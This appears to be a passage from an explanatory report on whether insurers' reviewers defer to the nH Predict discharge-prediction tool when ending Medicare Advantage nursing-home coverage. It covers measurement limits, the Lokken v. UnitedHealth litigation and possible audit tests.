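Death and readmission rates can miss serious harm, because a patient can be alive and out of hospital and still be much worse off. She may no longer be able to get to the toilet alone, which could mean a permanent move to a nursing home. She may fall and bruise a hip badly enough to stop walking, but not badly enough for a hospital to admit her. Readmission rates also exclude emergency room visits that end with the patient going home.

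Measures of time spent at home have a similar limitation, because they count a day when a woman cooks her own dinner the same as a day when her daughter lifts her out of bed. For a patient who needs someone present around the clock, as Millam did, leaving 6.3 days earlier requires about 150 hours of someone else's time. Families may give that time gladly, or a daughter may have to leave her job, but insurers' payment records include neither the care nor its effect on the family.

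Counts of insurer-covered days can also misrepresent patients who refuse to leave. Judith Sullivan, for instance, stayed for 18 days at her own expense. Her stay would look short in such a count, and if she then avoided the hospital, the data would wrongly suggest that a short stay did her no harm. Nursing homes' own assessment records can correct this, because they show when a patient was still in the building.

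Billing data do not record distress. A study that relies on them would count a patient who won every appeal and went home in good health as a complete success, even if the patient had spent weeks fighting one notice after another.

### How both readings can hold

Supporters of the tool say it cuts days of care that do little for patients. Critics reply that the average outcome can look reassuring even when some patients lost care they needed. Both claims can be true, because they concern different patients.

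In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, about a quarter would normally return to the hospital. The insurer ends 200 of their stays early. For 150 of those patients, the extra days would have been useless or harmful, since nursing homes spread infections, and leaving early cuts their chance of readmission from 24 percent to 20, which prevents six readmissions. The other 50 still need daily skilled care, and leaving early raises their chance from 24 percent to 36, which causes six. A study would find no change in readmissions, and the insurer would save money on all 200 stays, even though it had put a quarter of the people it sent home early at serious risk.

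The numbers are invented, but the benefit to the larger group is realistic because Lee and her colleagues linked unnecessary facility stays to infections. If ending such stays does some good, an average effect of zero is less reassuring than it seems, because some harm must be offsetting the benefit.

A real harm can also be too rare for a study to detect. If early discharges caused five extra readmissions per 1,000 patients, with no offsetting benefit, a simple comparison would need roughly 116,000 patients in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference from the normal rate of 24.5 percent. The comparison of the two Medicare programs is large enough, but a study of a few insurers' clients may not be, so a finding of no rise in readmissions might mean only that the study was too small to detect one.

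The cases critics cite, such as Walter's and Sullivan's, prove that some patients lost out, but not that many did. The evidence so far is consistent with either 2 or 50 of those 200 early discharges being mistakes. If 2 were, most people would call the prediction tool a good one that needs a faster way to fix errors, but if 50 were, they would want the insurer to stop using it this way.

### Data that would separate them

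Researchers could settle most of the argument if they knew, for each stay, whether the patient still met Medicare's coverage criteria when payment ended and whether leaving made the patient worse off.

| | Leaving did no lasting harm | Leaving made the patient worse |
|---|---|---|
| No longer met Medicare's test | The tool or reviewer saved low-value days | The decision was lawful but the patient suffered |
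| Still met Medicare's test | The insurer wrongly saved money, at little medical cost | The insurer wrongly cut off care the patient needed |

Blind reviews of randomly chosen files can settle the legal question. The medical question is harder and can only be answered for groups of patients, because nobody can observe the same patient both leaving and staying.

Differences between medical directors could provide the comparison. Humana's seven reviewers split four to three on a single file, and naviHealth's physicians presumably vary as well. If coordinators' referrals reach physicians roughly at random, the patients of strict and lenient physicians should be equally sick. Suppose strict physicians end payment in 60 percent of cases and lenient ones in 40 percent, and that 30 percent of the strict group and 27 percent of the lenient group are back in hospital within 60 days. The three-point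 gap must come from the 20 percent of patients whose coverage depended on which physician reviewed their case, so ending payment early raised their risk of readmission by 15 percentage points. Lee's team used differences between hospital physicians similarly. The result would apply to borderline patients, who are the group at issue in a dispute about cut-offs.

An insurer would have to release the predicted date, the day payment ended, the day the patient left and the reviewer's identity. Researchers could also use the predicted date to check whether harm is concentrated among patients who would have stayed far beyond it, as one would expect if the average is being used as a limit.

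Interviewers would then have to call patients thirty and ninety days after payment stops. They could ask whether the patients can wash and walk, whether they have fallen, who looks after them and what they have paid. The calls could start with patients who appealed, since their names and dates are already on file. *Can I Stay, or Must I Go Now?* (2026), a study of discharge appeals at a nursing facility, notes that researchers have published little about who these patients are or what becomes of them. But the calls would also have to include people who never appealed, because they make up most of the patients whom insurers refuse and nobody else is following them.

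## Checking from outside whether staff really decide

Interviews with discharged patients could show how an early cut-off affected them, but not who decided on it. A medical director's signature looks the same whether the physician studied the notes or just accepted the predicted date. Outsiders need evidence from inside the company to tell the difference, and *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, a lawsuit in federal court in Minnesota, is the best-documented attempt to get it.

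### What the plaintiffs allege

The estates of Gene Lokken and Dale Henry Tetzloff filed the suit in November 2023. Both men died while their appeals were pending, according to the *First Amended Class Action Complaint* of April 2024. That complaint no longer lists Tetzloff's estate among the plaintiffs and adds seven new ones.

Lokken was 91 when he fell at home in May 2022 and broke his leg and ankle. He entered a nursing facility as a hospice resident, very weak and unable to communicate, but began to improve after a month. In late June his orthopedic doctor replaced the splint with a removable boot and cleared him for physical therapy. UnitedHealthcare paid for the stay from July 1 and stopped on about July 20, saying more days were "not medically necessary." The family appealed. The rejection letter said he had no acute medical issues, since he could feed himself and needed little help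 with washing. He stayed on at a cost of $12,000 to $14,000 a month and died there in July 2023.

If this account is accurate, the rejection letter did not address whether Lokken needed daily therapy, because a patient can feed himself and still need it to learn to walk again. The complaint says his therapists thought he needed more intensive therapy, and alleges that UnitedHealthcare never looked at their notes. Medicare covers at most 100 days, so even if he had won completely, he would have received coverage for only about 80 more days, or roughly $32,000 to $37,000 of a bill that ran for a year. The account of his stay gives no predicted discharge date. nH Predict may have been the reason his coverage ended, but the facts are also consistent with a hurried physician ending it without seeing a prediction.

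UnitedHealth denies the central allegation, that it used nH Predict in place of physicians. Its lawyers say in UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Motion to Amend* (2026) that they have repeatedly told the plaintiffs this is false.

### Why a contract claim turns on who decided

In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed five of the seven claims, including unjust enrichment and insurance bad faith. He held that federal Medicare law preempts, or overrides, the state law they rely on. Two contract claims survived. One alleges that the company broke the terms of its members' plans. The other relies on the implied covenant of good faith and fair dealing, a duty courts read into contracts so that neither side deprives the other of the agreed benefits.

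The contract is the Evidence of Coverage, which sets out the terms of a member's plan. UnitedHealthcare's version stated that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions. According to a later discovery order from the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, Tunheim reasoned that a court could check, without applying Medicare law, whether the company had kept that promise. UnitedHealth asked for permission to seek reconsideration. Tunheim refused, but confirmed that the contract claims cover only breaches of the Evidence of Coverage.

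An appeal determines whether the patient still needed skilled care, while the contract claim depends on who made that decision. UnitedHealthcare could therefore win the lawsuit even if its physicians were wrong about every patient, as long as they really made the decisions. Patients could in principle prove a breach even if they no longer qualified for coverage, but they would struggle to show what they lost because of it.

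The wording leaves much open to dispute. Care coordinators are probably "clinical services staff", and UnitedHealth says a medical director decides on every notice ending payment for a nursing-facility stay. If a signature is enough, the company has a strong defense. Simeon Morbey and the plaintiffs' other lawyers argue in *Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* (2026) that it isn't. They say they are challenging a failure to make "any legitimate individual medical necessity determination", not individual medical judgments. On that view, a physician who signs without considering the patient also breaks the promise.

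UnitedHealth also objected that the plaintiffs had not finished Medicare's appeals process, which patients normally must do before taking a benefits dispute to court. The plaintiffs argued that they should be excused because of the long waits, the alleged cycle of new denials and UnitedHealthcare's alleged practice of paying before a case can reach the last stage. They added that appeal reviewers can only restore one patient's benefits, not change how an insurer uses its software.

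Tunheim let the two contract claims go ahead despite the unfinished appeals. The ruling doesn't confirm the alleged cycle of denials, because a judge at this stage assumes the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true. The plaintiffs' most persuasive reason is that reviewers have limited powers, since this holds even if UnitedHealthcare handles every appeal in good faith.

### What UnitedHealth has to hand over

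Discovery is the stage of a lawsuit at which each side can demand evidence from the other. In August 2025, UnitedHealth asked the court to limit discovery at first to whether the company had used nH Predict in place of medical directors for the named plaintiffs. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins, who handles discovery in the case, refused in the court's *Order on Motion to Amend Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2025). UnitedHealth's plan would have been quicker and cheaper, but it takes evidence from many patients to see whether physicians routinely defer to the prediction. A handful of files, each with a physician's signature, would reveal little about that.

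The plaintiffs then asked for documents and names in seven categories. Elkins ruled on March 9, 2026.

| Category | UnitedHealth must produce | Elkins refused |
|---|---|---|
| Policies for post-acute care | Policies and training for skilled nursing since January 2017; internal discussion and analysis of nH Predict | Material on rehabilitation and long-term hospitals; documents on compliance with general medical standards |
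| The tool itself | Documents on its design, goals, approval and use; the names of its developers | Its data, rules, source code and underlying medical guidelines |
| Money | Documents on buying naviHealth to handle post-acute claims, and on projected savings | The companies' overall value, revenue and profits |
| Investigations | Documents on government inquiries into nH Predict or other AI in post-acute claims | Internal investigations of other algorithms |
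| Staff incentives | Evaluation, pay and discipline records for coordinators and medical directors since November 2017 | Disciplinary records of all other naviHealth employees |
| Oversight of AI | The AI Review Board's documents on nH Predict and its members' names | Nothing |
| People who end coverage | Names and contact details of those involved in notices to 300 patients; everyone who trains staff to use nH Predict | The names of all the thousands of staff involved |

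The AI Review Board is UnitedHealth's internal body for overseeing artificial intelligence. When the plaintiffs asked about a "Responsible AI Board", the company replied that no such board existed, and only later acknowledged the AI Review Board. The company may simply have been answering a badly worded request literally. The board's papers could show whether anyone at the company ever checked how the prediction affects reviewers.

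Elkins left out rehabilitation and long-term hospitals because UnitedHealth submitted a declaration that naviHealth doesn't use nH Predict there, and the plaintiffs offered no evidence against it. This weakens the claim in their complaint that the tool was to blame for all their denials, because one plaintiff, Frank Perry, twice lost coverage in a rehabilitation hospital.

Elkins explained why older documents were relevant by citing the Senate report for the claim that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The timing is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the rate was already 8.7 percent in 2019 and most of the rise came after 2020. The rate also covers types of facility where the company says it doesn't use the tool.

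UnitedHealth originally had 21 days to comply. InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial* reports that the company got another month after citing the volume of data and the difficulty of collecting nearly nine years of records. Elkins granted another short extension on May 4 (*Order Granting Defendants' Unopposed Motion for Extension of Time*, 2026).

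### The dispute over damages

The plaintiffs want to represent other members as well as themselves. To do that, they need class certification, a ruling that the members' claims are similar enough to try together. Whether they get it could depend on how they measure the members' losses.

One measure of damages is the care that UnitedHealthcare should have paid for. Calculating it would require working out how many more days Medicare's test would have allowed each patient. The other measure is overpayment, based on the argument that members paid for a plan that promised individual review and that a plan without it was worth less. This fits a class action much better because a price difference could apply to everyone in the class. But it is also difficult to apply because premiums vary. Glennette Kell paid $130 a month and another plaintiff, Darlene Buckner, paid $441.08, while many members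 pay no premium.

In March 2026, the plaintiffs asked for the bids that UnitedHealthcare had submitted to CMS since 2017. A bid projects the monthly cost of covering a member, and CMS has to approve it. According to UnitedHealth Group, the plaintiffs said in an April call that they suspected the bids misstated how much care members would use, leading CMS to approve rates that were too high. UnitedHealth called the theory baseless. In August it asked to add a defense based on the filed-rate doctrine, which bars courts from awarding damages by comparing a rate a regulator approved with the rate it might otherwise have approved.

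The plaintiffs replied that the request came too late. In *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), they point out that they alleged overpayment in the original complaint and wrote of a "price premium" in July 2024. UnitedHealth had told them about the defense on May 14, 2026, but waited until August 10 to ask the court. They also cite a 2023 decision in which the same court held that the doctrine didn't protect a practice the company had never disclosed to its regulator.

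Elkins sided with UnitedHealth on September 1, after a 41-minute hearing, according to the court's *Scheduling Order* (2026). Her decision lets the company raise the defense but doesn't establish that the defense applies. If it does, the plaintiffs will have to rely more on each patient's own losses, which are harder to try as a class.

### Where the two lawsuits stand

The timetable has slipped repeatedly. The court's *Scheduling Order* (2025) required the plaintiffs to request class certification by September 18, 2026. In May, the *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) moved that deadline to December 31, 2026, and the trial-ready date to December 2027. Elkins has since given the plaintiffs an extra month, until October 14, to submit their experts' reports, and told both sides to propose other new dates. Georgetown Law, which tracks the case, lists another scheduling order on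 September 18, so the December deadline may have moved too.

As of August 10, 2026, almost three years after the suit began, neither side had taken a deposition, the sworn questioning of a witness before trial. The plaintiffs' lawyers had therefore not questioned any medical director or coordinator under oath. Perry and two other plaintiffs who were alive when they joined the suit, Carol Clemens and William Hull, had died by then.

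Bloomberg Law's *UnitedHealth Unit Defeats Class Bid Over HIV Prevention Coverage* (2026) reports that a different judge in the same court refused to certify a class because the patients had no reliable way to identify who had received the services at issue. Their expert had inferred it from claims data. The *Lokken* plaintiffs can probably identify patients for whom naviHealth ran nH Predict if the company kept the reports. Showing that the prediction drove the decisions will be harder, and without evidence of a common practice, the court may decide it must examine each case separately.

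*Barrows v. Humana*, in federal court in western Kentucky, makes similar allegations against a naviHealth customer. Georgetown Law's *Declaratory and injunctive relief enjoining claim handling practices* lists *Barrows* and *Lokken* as Medicare Advantage cases about artificial intelligence. The parties in *Barrows* were still filing briefs in May 2025, three months after Tunheim ruled in *Lokken*.

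A verdict in one case wouldn't settle the other, because each insurer has its own contracts with members. Humana can point to its written policy that clinicians keep the authority to decide. But it relied on a contractor that a competitor has owned since 2020, so its case also raises the question of how much an insurer knows about the way a contractor's staff decide on its behalf.

The two suits may never produce a public answer, because companies often settle and documents from discovery can stay confidential. A regulator or independent auditor could look for the same evidence without waiting for a trial. Five kinds of evidence would be especially useful.

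### Cut-offs on the predicted date

An auditor could start by comparing the predicted date with the last day of payment for every stay that an insurer ended in a year. If physicians follow patients' needs, the gaps between the two dates should vary about as much as recovery times do. Assuming a normal distribution with the 6.4-day standard deviation from the earlier example, about 185 of every 1,000 stays would end within a day of the prediction. An insurer that ended 500 of every 1,000 stays that close to the prediction would need to explain why.

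Payment could end near the predicted date for innocent reasons. Coordinators use nH Predict to help schedule reviews, so that may be when somebody looks at the file. Insurers also approve days in blocks, which makes end dates cluster. And if staff update the estimate as the patient progresses, the final version will be close to the last day of payment regardless of who decides. The auditor would therefore need the first estimate, every revision and the result of each review. The most useful figure would be how often a review on the predicted day leads to more covered days, because if it almost never does, the review is probably a formality.

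A software update would provide stronger evidence. If a new version shortened the predictions for hip fractures by two days, and payment for those patients immediately began ending two days earlier, the prediction would be the likely cause, because patients' medical needs would not have changed overnight.

*Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* lists denials that came about 8 to 19 days into care and treats the similar stories as evidence of nH Predict's influence. The list can't show that influence because it counts days from the start of care, so readers can't tell how close each cut-off came to the patient's predicted date. Strict reviewers without any software could also produce the same pattern.

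No court or agency has proposed using clustering as a test; the idea is inferred from how the tool works. The closest proposal is the inspector general's call for data on individual requests, but those are requests for admission. For this test, CMS would have to extend the collection to terminations and add the predicted discharge date.

### Requests for more days

Former coordinators said that most of their requests to extend care past the predicted date failed. An auditor could check this in an insurer's records by counting how many requests coordinators made and how many succeeded.

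A high approval rate for requests to extend care can mean that physicians listen to coordinators, or that coordinators have learned to ask only when approval is certain. Suppose that in each of two offices, 1,000 patients reach their predicted discharge date and 300 of them still need skilled care. In the first office, coordinators request more days for 280 of the 300, and physicians grant 140 of those requests, or 50 percent. In the second, coordinators worried about their targets make only 50 requests, and physicians grant 45, or 90 percent. The second office leaves 255 patients without days they needed, compared with 160 in the first.

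Records can also miss requests. A coordinator may raise a case at the weekly rounds, be told it has no chance and never file a request. To find such cases, an independent clinician would have to read a sample of files that contain no extension request.

The discovery order gives the plaintiffs a partial way to do this. They can contact the coordinators and medical directors involved in ending coverage for 300 patients, and ask them what they requested and what happened. If the 300 are a random sample, an estimate from their cases would have a margin of error of up to about six percentage points. But the order doesn't specify how to choose the patients, and a sample that either side picked would be much less informative. Some staff will also remember poorly, hold a grudge or fear for their jobs.

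### Time on each file

Review software typically logs when a physician opens a file and when he signs the decision. A physician who signs 40 seconds after opening a 100-page file can't have read it. Such logs matter in *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, a California lawsuit about a different system and other kinds of care. The plaintiffs allege, citing ProPublica, that Cigna's physicians spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim they rejected in bulk.

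A short review can still be careful. The medical director may have already discussed the patient at rounds, or may be relying on a good summary by the coordinator, which CMS allows. Some files are also easy, for example when the patient walks unaided and has finished therapy. Long reviews also prove little, since a file can stay open while the physician does something else. The log is therefore best used to rule out a real review, and is only weak evidence that one took place.

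Comparing how long approvals and denials take would also help. If a physician needs a two-minute note to deny more days but a 15-minute justification to grant them, a busy day will favor denial even if nobody tells the physician to deny. No regulator currently seems to ask for these times, and the March order doesn't specifically require UnitedHealth to produce them, so this test too is an inference.

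### Decisions without the prediction

The most direct evidence would come from the experiment suggested earlier, in which only half of the medical directors see the prediction. An auditor could run it on closed files, with the patient's name and the outcome removed. If those who saw the prediction ended payment in 60 percent of cases and the others in 45 percent, the prediction would have changed the decision in about 15 of every 100 cases. Detecting that difference would take about 350 decisions.

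Reviewers would sometimes disagree anyway, as Humana's did, so an auditor who asked one physician twice, or two physicians once each, could easily mistake ordinary inconsistency for the software's influence. Random assignment avoids this because ordinary inconsistency should affect both groups equally.

The experiment could also miss some of the predicted date's influence. A coordinator who knew the date may have written the notes with it in mind, for example by describing the patient as "on track for discharge". Hiding the date from the physician wouldn't remove its effect on the notes. Reviewers who know they are being tested may also read more carefully than usual.

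A difference between the groups wouldn't prove that the prediction made decisions worse, either. If nH Predict is informative, reviewers who see it might catch stays that have gone on too long. To separate this from deference, the auditor could show different physicians the same file with an invented date, day 14 for some and day 20 for others. An invented date contains no information about the patient, so a physician whose decision on day 17 depends on it is deferring to the number. Independent clinicians could then judge which decisions met Medicare's test.

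I know of no regulator that requires such an experiment.

The closest official proposal came in October 2024, when Senate staff called for CMS to make sure predictive tools don't unduly influence human reviewers. UnitedHealth may have run its own test. If it did, the AI Review Board's documents should contain a record of it.

### Pay and discipline

The fifth kind of evidence is whether staff gain or lose by following the date. UnitedHealth had offered the plaintiffs only the performance measures for medical directors who handle skilled nursing claims. Elkins added the measures for coordinators, the staff known to have worked under the 3 percent and 1 percent targets.

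These records could show that the company rewarded agreement with the prediction, but not that the reward changed anyone's decisions, since some employees ignore their targets. A manager can also press staff to follow the date without writing it into a bonus plan, so the records may not show all the pressure on staff. Disciplinary files are particularly hard to interpret. Amber Lynch's dismissal, for example, involved late paperwork as well as length of stay.

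The records are more useful when combined with the other data. naviHealth tightened its target margin between 2022 and 2023. If coordinators requested fewer extensions in early 2023 and payment began to end closer to the predicted date, and neither change occurred at insurers without such a target, the target would be a likely cause. An auditor would have to allow for the change in how naviHealth treated short stays, which may have happened at the same time.

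### What CMS and the insurers' committees check

Since January 2024, federal regulations (section 422.137) have required every Medicare Advantage insurer that uses prior authorization or similar controls to have a utilization management committee, led by the insurer's medical director. Most members must be practicing physicians, at least one of them independent of the insurer, and at least one must be an expert in the care of elderly or disabled people. The committee reviews the insurer's policies at least once a year and may approve only those that comply with Medicare's coverage rules.

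This check covers policies, not what staff do with them. A committee could approve a rule that "the clinician makes the final decision" without learning how often clinicians depart from the predicted date. The committee's basic duties don't require it to look at reviewers' time, their requests for more days or their performance targets.

CMS's own audits examine individual cases. Auditors take lists of decisions from the insurer, sample cases from them and check whether the insurer met its deadlines, sent proper notices and applied Medicare's criteria. In 2024 the agency added audits of compliance with the 2023 coverage rule. These audits can catch a denial that the notes don't support, whether a person or an algorithm was behind it.

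An audit of case files is less suited to finding out who decided. If a physician signs ten denials unread and nine happen to be right, the auditor will find one error, the same as if the physician had reviewed all ten carefully and made one mistake. CMS could reasonably answer that patients care more about correct decisions than about how a reviewer reached them. But an audit covers a small sample, and in borderline cases, where a predicted date is most likely to change the decision, either decision may look defensible on paper.

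The Senate staff's other two recommendations would improve the statistics. They asked CMS to collect prior authorization data for each type of service and to run targeted audits when an insurer's denial rate rises sharply. Under this system, the jump in UnitedHealthcare's denial rate in 2021 might have prompted an audit before the rate rose further in 2022. Neither measure would necessarily reveal a change in how insurers end stays.

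For terminations, CMS would need the predicted date and its revisions, the last covered day, any request for an extension, and the time each reviewer spent on the file. Collecting this for every stay would be a burden, and insurers could fairly object that a high rate of agreement with a prediction isn't proof of wrongdoing. A random sample would be enough to identify insurers that need a closer look. Some of the data already exists, since naviHealth must have recorded both predicted and actual days to measure its coordinators against a 1 percent target.
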